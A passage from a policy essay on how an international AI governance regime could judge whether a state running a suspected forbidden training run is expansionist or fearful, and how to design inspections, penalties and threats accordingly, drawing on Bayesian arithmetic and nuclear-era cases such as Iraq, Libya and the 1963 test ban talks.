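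A state's answer would depend on what it believes about the race as well as what it wants. Daley notes that warning appeals to states that do not expect a small lead to become permanent. A leading state that does expect this has little reason to join, and it might refuse because it wants to dominate or because it fears falling behind. A state that is already behind would gain from seeing its rival's plans whatever its aims, so its acceptance is weak evidence of those aims and tells an observer less than the leading state's acceptance would.

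The state must also give something up by accepting the limit, which Beijing did not do in its November agreement on human control of military AI. Jervis's idea of splitting a large exchange into small ones, such as a tenth of each state's chips at a time, would protect the participants, but for a similar reason they wouldn't learn much about each other. In the two-round game, at a trust of 0.2, the first step would have to be worth 0.4 of the next to put off a hostile player, and a tenth is well below that.

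#### An offer of inspection

A state that isn't hiding anything forbidden may still have secrets to protect. Inspectors who check the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble compute, which sites serve its armed forces and how its best laboratory works. Daley adds that AI makes this worse, because a rival can combine harmless-looking records with satellite pictures and hiring data, and can analyse them again years later with better tools.

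Nuclear negotiators faced this problem in 1963. They could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake using instruments alone, so a complete test ban required inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The Soviet Union had an obvious reason to worry about spying, so its refusal to allow four more inspections did not prove that it planned to cheat.

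A state's acceptance of inspections can also mislead. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. An expansionist state might therefore admit inspectors to a data centre that had finished a forbidden training run the week before.

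Both problems make a state's answer less informative than in the earlier calculation. If the fear of spying cut acceptance by security seekers from 60 to 30 per cent, a refusal would raise the chance that the state is expansionist from 50 to only 55 per cent. If easy concealment raised acceptance by expansionist states from 15 to 45 per cent while acceptance by security seekers stayed at 60 per cent, an acceptance would lower that chance from 50 to only 43 per cent.

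A regime can improve the test by making it safer for honest states to accept inspections. It can do this by designing inspections to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, which Daley calls filterability. The inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors took away. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined foreign intelligence service.

The regime can make faking harder by tracking chips, as the draft treaty proposes. In *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in safeguards, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also propose that inspectors test a random sample of new chips for tampering. Testing one in every thousand would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered ones. Hidden clusters would still be the weak point, and inspections are much less informative if the regime cannot roughly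 estimate how many unregistered chips exist.

#### A lifted threat

The deterrence and spiral models differ most in what they predict when a regime lifts a threat. A regime could suspend a planned chip cut-off for six months and see whether the state discloses its hidden work. A frightened state would have less reason to hide, while an expansionist one would face a smaller penalty and might conclude that the regime had lost its resolve.

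The suspension should be easy to reverse and should not deliver the chips that a forbidden run needs. Otherwise, the test might help an expansionist state win while revealing its type. A suspension with a known end date is a weak test because a patient expansionist state could pass by doing nothing for six months. The regime could leave the end date open and keep checking during the suspension.

A state will respond to the offer only if it believes that good conduct will be rewarded. Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when a state lacks that belief. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar summary, recounts that Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991. Its officials still acted as though they had something to hide, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995. The United States invaded in 2003, believing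 that the weapons still existed.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains that Iraq's leaders were unlikely to get sanctions lifted whether they admitted more about their past weapons or kept denying them. They also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out orders. An observer who assumed that a compliant state would behave openly, or that officials' conduct always reflected their leader's wishes, would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

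An AI regime could reduce the first problem by promising in advance not to extend a state's punishment if it confesses to an old violation. It would have less control over the second. A laboratory director might hide a training run from the government as well as from the inspectors.

#### The timing of a build-up

The timing of a state's actions can help show whether it is reacting to a threat or following an earlier plan. If a state doubled its chip orders a month after a threat and cut them when the threat ended, fear is a plausible explanation. If it placed the same orders two years before anyone threatened it, the threat cannot have caused them.

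The regime needs to know when a state made a decision, which may be long before the results are visible. A data centre that opens after a threat may depend on land, power and chips that the government arranged well beforehand. Contracts, planning permits and requests for grid connections are better evidence of the decision date than the opening is. An expansionist state that expected a threat could also prepare plans before it came and later present them as a response.

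An early start does not prove ambition either. In the earlier example of a spiral, the government began its forbidden run before the regime had threatened it, because it suspected a rival. The timeline should therefore include the rival's advances as well as the regime's threats. Even a close match in timing might be a coincidence, since cheaper chips can lead two countries to expand at the same time.

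Companies also make the record harder to interpret. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may have different motives from their governments. A burst of construction might reflect a company's hopes for a new product rather than its government's plans. Even scholars who know far more than a regime would can disagree about dates, as Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter do about when Iraq's weapons programme began.

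### Combining the tests

Several tests can be much more informative than one, but only if a state cannot fake them all in the same way. Suppose that, as with the inspection offer, a security seeker has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test and an expansionist state has a 15 per cent chance. If the results are independent, three passes lower the chance that the state is expansionist from 50 per cent to 20, then 6, then below 2.

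Suppose instead that any state that passes the first test, whether expansionist or security-seeking, would also pass the other two. The second and third results then add no information, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. An expansionist state may keep to a small limit, admit inspectors to declared sites and behave well during a pause, all because it is waiting for a better time to expand. A record of when it ordered its chips would then be more useful than another promise, because the state cannot change its earlier decisions, although it can hide or falsify the documents.

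### How officials misjudge intentions

Even good tests can fail if officials ignore the results or pay attention to the wrong ones. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents to find out what evidence governments used to judge an adversary's aims. She studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the United States judged the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Leaders relied heavily on vivid events and personal impressions, while intelligence services relied on counts of weapons.

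Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 with the impression of "a man who could be relied upon". Meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to persuade Ronald Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. Both leaders drew on personal impressions, but Reagan's proved far more accurate. Leaders of an AI regime who meet a suspected violator should treat a feeling of rapport with caution, since aggressive and fearful states both have a reason to create it.

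Personal feeling can also increase suspicion. Carter thought he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter felt personally deceived and decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the invasion as mainly defensive. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had already concluded that the Soviets had a larger plan.

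Some disagreement of this sort is reasonable, but both sides should revise their estimates when they see new evidence. With the odds used earlier, Bayes' rule implies that an official who puts the chance that a state is expansionist at 80 per cent should lower it to 50 when the state accepts inspection, and a colleague who started at 20 per cent should lower it to 6. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, did not change his mind about Soviet aims when Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in missiles or withdrew from Afghanistan, and he still held his view after leaving office.

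American intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s, which contributed to their exaggerated view of Soviet hostility. They did not revise that view until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state. Their reasoning was also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet aims to predict future Soviet forces, then used those predictions as evidence of Soviet aims.

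British military planners made the opposite mistake in a similar way. In April 1938, they calculated that the German army would not be ready for war before January 1942. They tended to assume that Germany would not risk a war until it was ready, but war came in September 1939. An AI regime's technical staff would risk repeating both errors, because chips are what they can count. A large stock of chips shows what a state could do, but it is much weaker evidence of what the state wants. A state with a small stock may not wait until it has more before it acts.

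Yarhi-Milo's evidence shows what officials noticed, which may differ from what they should have noticed, since she did not set out to measure whose judgements were correct. All three cases also concern Western democracies assessing dictatorships. Still, the pattern suggests that a regime should keep the people who count chips in close contact with those who meet foreign leaders, and ask both groups how their evidence would differ if the state were the other type.

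It should also ask them to write down their estimates before a test begins. In July 1937, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, named a test in advance. He was reluctant to believe that Germany had aggressive plans against Britain unless it broke the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. Germany took Austria, the Sudetenland and Prague before it renounced that agreement in April 1939. Henderson had considered what a peaceful Germany would do, but not how likely an aggressive Germany was to keep a naval limit while it prepared to expand on land.

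## How should a regime threaten when it cannot tell?

Tests of a state's intentions may give an AI regime only a probability, and a suspected training run would continue while the regime sought a better estimate. How sure the regime needs to be before it threatens depends on whether it would lose more by threatening a frightened state or by not threatening one that wanted gains.

### How sure is sure enough?

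Let p be the chance that the suspected state is expansionist. Let S be the loss from threatening a security seeker, and E the loss from failing to threaten an expansionist state. If the right choice costs nothing, threatening has an expected loss of (1 − p) × S and holding back has an expected loss of p × E. Threatening is therefore the better choice if:

p > S ÷ (S + E)

If S is 30 and E is 70, the threshold is 0.3, so the regime should threaten even some states it thinks are probably harmless. Swapping the two losses raises the threshold to 0.7.

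| Chance that the state is expansionist | S = 30, E = 70: loss from threatening / holding back | Better choice | S = 70, E = 30: loss from threatening / holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 / 14 | Hold back | 56 / 6 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 15 / 35 | Threaten | 35 / 15 | Hold back |
| 0.8 | 6 / 56 | Threaten | 14 / 24 | Threaten |

Two officials can thus agree that the odds are even and still give opposite advice, because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

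For AI, S is large if the threatened state can continue its project in secret. It might expel the inspectors, hide its chips and cut corners on safety to finish before an attack. S is larger still if the state has nuclear weapons. E is large if the project is close to giving its owner dominance or to escaping control, and the regime would have no later chance to stop it. E is smaller if the regime can wait and threaten later, as it often could with a half-built data centre.

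Near superintelligence, both losses would probably grow. If S were 300 and E were 700, the threshold would still be 0.3, so greater danger does not by itself justify threats, though it does make better evidence more valuable. At even odds, the expected loss from the better choice rises from 15 to 150, so an inspection that settled the question would be worth ten times as much.

E should also include only the loss that a threat would prevent. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, reports in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on who counts. If a threat would stop three expansionist states in ten, E falls from 70 to 21 and the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.59. Pauly found that threats against nuclear programmes did much better, winning concessions in 15 of 21 attempts. That rate would put the threshold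 at about 0.38, but he counted any concession, including temporary ones.

The calculation fails for a state that is both expansionist and insecure, because it assumes that either threatening or holding back is right. Suppose such a state would do 60 in damage if threatened and 50 if left alone. The regime would leave it alone and avoid 10 in damage, when a threat combined with a believable promise of safety might have prevented most of the remaining 50. Jervis also argues, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, that a state that is very dissatisfied, or expects its position to get much worse, can rationally attack even when attacking brings only a slight military advantage. A threat without a promise of safety gives such a state reason to expect a worse future.

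Officials may also skew their estimates without noticing. Jervis observed that leaders hide trade-offs from themselves. A leader who dreads giving way persuades himself that standing firm is unlikely to lead to war, while one who dreads war comes to think that retreat would do little harm. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) gives the example of Finland in the winter of 1939, when the Soviet Union was demanding a military base. Finns who thought a concession would be disastrous also believed that the Soviets would back down, and those who thought it harmless believed that the Soviets would fight, although neither group's view of the concession implied its view of the Soviets.

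An official who concludes that p is high, S is low and E is high should therefore be a little suspicious of how neatly the estimates fit together. A regime could ask different people to estimate each number. Jervis also wanted governments to employ devil's advocates, preferably people who really held the unpopular view, and he accepted that this would take time and cause quarrels.

### Threats that survive a wrong guess

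Jervis advised avoiding policies that fail badly when others do not behave as expected, and building in a large margin of error. He thought it unreasonable to expect American commanders to have foreseen the attack on Pearl Harbor or to have kept the base on constant alert, which would have wrecked an urgent training programme. But he thought they should have looked for a way to insure against an attack while disrupting training as little as possible.

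For an AI regime, the equivalent is a threat that does less harm if the target turns out to be a security seeker. Such a threat may also stop fewer expansionist states, and the regime can use the same arithmetic to work out how much weakening to accept. Suppose a redesigned threat would cut S from 30 to 10 but add an average loss of R when the target is expansionist, because it would stop fewer such states. At even odds, the redesign is worthwhile if R is below 20. If the regime is 80 per cent sure that the state is expansionist, R has to be below 5. A deterrence theorist who objects to a safeguard is in effect arguing that R is large.

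### The promise inside the threat

Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". A state that expects to be attacked even if it complies has a reason to do the forbidden thing sooner. *The Diplomacy of Violence* adds that the victim has to know what the threatener wants and may also need to be told what the threatener does not want.

Pauly argues that threateners face an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise not to punish a target that complies. A leader who gathers a large coalition to frighten a target may be unable to call the coalition off. The target may also expect punishment over some other dispute, or fear that its concession will reveal past wrongdoing and bring new demands. Such fears can be reasonable. In 1975, Henry Kissinger urged air strikes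 on Cambodia as a lesson to others, even after it had released the crew of the *Mayaguez*.

Pauly studied South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and concluded that concessions followed the target's growing belief that it would be safe more closely than its growing fear of punishment. He had to infer those beliefs from documents and interviews, and other things were changing at the same time, including the governments in Washington and Tehran. Iran's behaviour in 2003 fits his conclusion less well, because it scaled back its nuclear weapons work under severe threats although nobody had offered it assurances. But it gave up only part of the work and moved the programme underground and into activities that were easier to deny. An AI regime that got the same result would have slowed a project but would no longer be able to observe it.

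Deterrence theorists can fairly object that some assurances suggest a lack of resolve. A promise to leave a compliant state alone does not weaken the threat, but a coercer that gives up its means of punishment to make the promise convincing has less to threaten with.

### One schedule of penalties for everyone

Members could agree on the penalties before anyone is under suspicion, and apply them to every member that breaks a limit. A state that received a warning would learn that it had broken a limit, which is less alarming than learning that its rivals had decided to act against it. It would also know that those rivals faced the same penalty. Schelling thought a deterrer could often arrange its threat in advance like this without seeming hostile.

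There is little evidence that governments take a general rule less personally than a threat aimed at them alone. In the survey about disputed islands, Americans were less willing to resist China's demand when China had a record of keeping a deal. Consistency therefore probably helps, but no one in that survey read about a common rule. Applying a rule equally would also be hard under the draft treaty, because its consensus requirement would let the United States and China each block a penalty against itself. A penalty schedule that spared the two strongest members would confirm the suspicions of a smaller state that already distrusted the regime.

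A deterrence theorist would object that a published schedule lets a government accept the penalty if it values a forbidden run highly enough. Governments that might one day face the penalty themselves also have a reason to set it low. The regime could fix the first penalties and leave later ones open, which would make the consequences harder to calculate but would bring back some of the uncertainty that frightens a security seeker.

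### A penalty that ends when the violation ends

Police officers sometimes use a "come-along" hold, which hurts a prisoner only when he resists. Schelling used it to illustrate a threat that gets someone to cooperate, because the pain stops as soon as he walks. A penalty tied to one training run, and lifted when the run stops, would work the same way. A security seeker could escape it without giving up anything else.

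Governments often attach one punishment to several demands. Suppose a regime wants a state to stop a training run and release a detained inspector, and threatens a single penalty of 200 until it does both. A state that meets one demand still suffers the whole 200, so it may meet neither. If each demand carried its own penalty of 100, stopping the run would immediately halve the punishment.

In Pauly's account, South Africa's leaders in the 1970s and 1980s believed that giving way on nuclear weapons would bring no relief, because other countries were also punishing them for apartheid. Separating the two demands would have had its own drawback, since many people would have refused, with good reason, to trade one against the other. Saddam Hussein similarly concluded in the 1990s that compliance would bring no relief, telling his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions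 without inspectors". Iran, by contrast, got its nuclear sanctions separated from others before it accepted limits in 2015.

The person making the promise must also be able to keep it. In 2017, Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. In September 2023, Iran released five Americans in return for access to $6 billion of its own money, held in Qatar. Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel before Iran had spent any of the money, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze it again. An AI regime would need to settle in advance who can lift a penalty, and prevent unrelated disputes from affecting that decision.

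A violator could abuse this design by running its chips until the penalty hurt, stopping to get relief, and then starting again with everything it had learned. This weakness is serious for AI because a partly trained model keeps its value. The regime could define stopping to include handing over or deleting the model, and could restore the penalty automatically after a second breach. It would still be hard to prove that no copy of the model remained.

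### Warning in private first

A government can obey a secret warning without visibly submitting. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that provocation may help explain why states often make coercive demands in private first, and why their public demands are rarely explicit. A private warning also leaves the regime able to threaten exposure. Pauly and Nutt (2021) argue in *Caught Red-Handed* that a state with proof of wrongdoing can use this threat to blackmail the wrongdoer while still letting it save face.

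Showing the accused the proof can also make confession safer. Iraq's admissions in the 1990s consistently matched what it thought its enemies already knew. In 2003, the United States and Britain showed Libya some of their intelligence on the black-market network that supplied its nuclear programme, so its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, could see that a confession would tell them little they did not know. He gave up the programme that year. Pauly found that Qaddafi responded to the invasion of Iraq, and to Saddam's capture, by asking for more assurance, though many people credit the invasion for his decision. Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and any government offered a similar bargain will remember that.

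A deterrence theorist would object that a private threat is easy to drop, so the target may think it is a bluff. The threat also gives a violator time to hide evidence and may reveal how the regime detected the violation. A deadline for publication addresses the first problem, but if a cluster could pass the main limit in 28 hours, the deadline would have to be only hours away.

The regime may not be able to keep the secret anyway. Pauly and Nutt expect a state with proof but little leverage to share the proof with other states, and to publish it if it distrusts those with more leverage. A small member with evidence against the United States or China might well do that.

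### Taking away chips without endangering the state

Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force. They turn off the water and electricity and wait, because steady pressure is less likely to start a fight. Cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day, and the side doing it faces no single moment when it might lose its nerve. This makes the threat both less provocative and easier to believe, which is unusual.

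Withholding chips does some good even if the target never changes its mind. Schelling distinguished coercion, which influences an opponent's choices, from brute force, which targets its strength. A state that does not receive 10,000 new chips cannot train with them, whatever its motives. Refusing delivery is therefore a form of the insurance Jervis recommended.

The 1941 oil embargo on Japan shows that this approach is limited by how much the target depends on what is withheld. A regime that switched off chips already running hospitals or air defences would endanger the state, even if it meant only to stop a training run. It could exempt such uses, but a violator might then hide its training run among them.

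Deterrence theorists would object that the penalty is slow and mild, which is true for a state that already has the chips it needs. They might want the regime to threaten force from the start. Pauly's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* advises against using military signals to make North Korea disarm and would reserve them for deterring an attack, because compellence can undermine deterrence. It is harder to make a state give up nuclear weapons it already has than an unfinished model. Still, an AI regime could follow similar advice by keeping force as the last penalty on its schedule and not moving bombers to get a data centre closed.

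### A finding before a penalty

Several of these safeguards fail if the regime accuses the wrong state. In the earlier example, intelligence services flagged an average of 1.8 forbidden runs and 4.9 innocent sites. Suppose independent inspectors then examined every flagged site, again confirming 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly confirming 5 per cent of innocent sites. They would uphold about 1.6 correct accusations and 0.2 false ones. The share of false accusations would fall from nearly three-quarters to about 13 per cent, but the inspectors would dismiss one in ten of the real violations that had been flagged.

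This works only if the inspectors make different mistakes from the intelligence services. If both relied on the same satellite pictures, the second check would add little. The inspectors would also have to seem fair to the accused state. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to stay out of politics, but Pauly notes that the information its inspections reveal is highly political. A panel that answered to the United States and China would have more trouble seeming fair.

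Deterrence theorists object mainly to delay, and for AI the objection is strong. A violator could argue about access until its run was finished, and a regime that waited for certainty would teach others to do the same. One answer is to separate holding measures from penalties. The regime could suspend new chip deliveries as soon as it had a credible suspicion, give inspectors a few days, and impose a penalty only after a finding. An innocent state would lose a few days of deliveries. But a suspension does not stop a run on chips the state already has, so for the fastest cases the regime would need the state to agree in advance to pause a suspected run during an inquiry.

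### How complicated can a threat be?

These safeguards conflict. An automatic penalty leaves no time for a private warning, and publishing a finding ends the secrecy that would have let a government save face. A regime would have to choose an order, such as a private warning with a short suspension, then an inspection, then a public finding and the listed penalty.

Jervis doubted that governments could fine-tune their threats. They often try to apply just enough pressure to look serious without driving the other side to desperation, but he thought this usually fails because the target interprets the message through what it already believes. In early 1965, the American official John McNaughton argued against sending Marines to Vietnam first because their tanks would suggest that the Americans meant to stay. An airborne brigade without heavy equipment would hint that the United States might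 leave after a settlement. Jervis used the episode to show how subtle such messages can become, and wrote that even a plain, crude threat is hard to get across.

An AI regime should therefore be able to state its threat in one or two sentences that a frightened minister could repeat correctly to a cabinet. It should specify which run must stop and by when, what the state will lose if the run continues, and what the regime will leave alone if the run stops.
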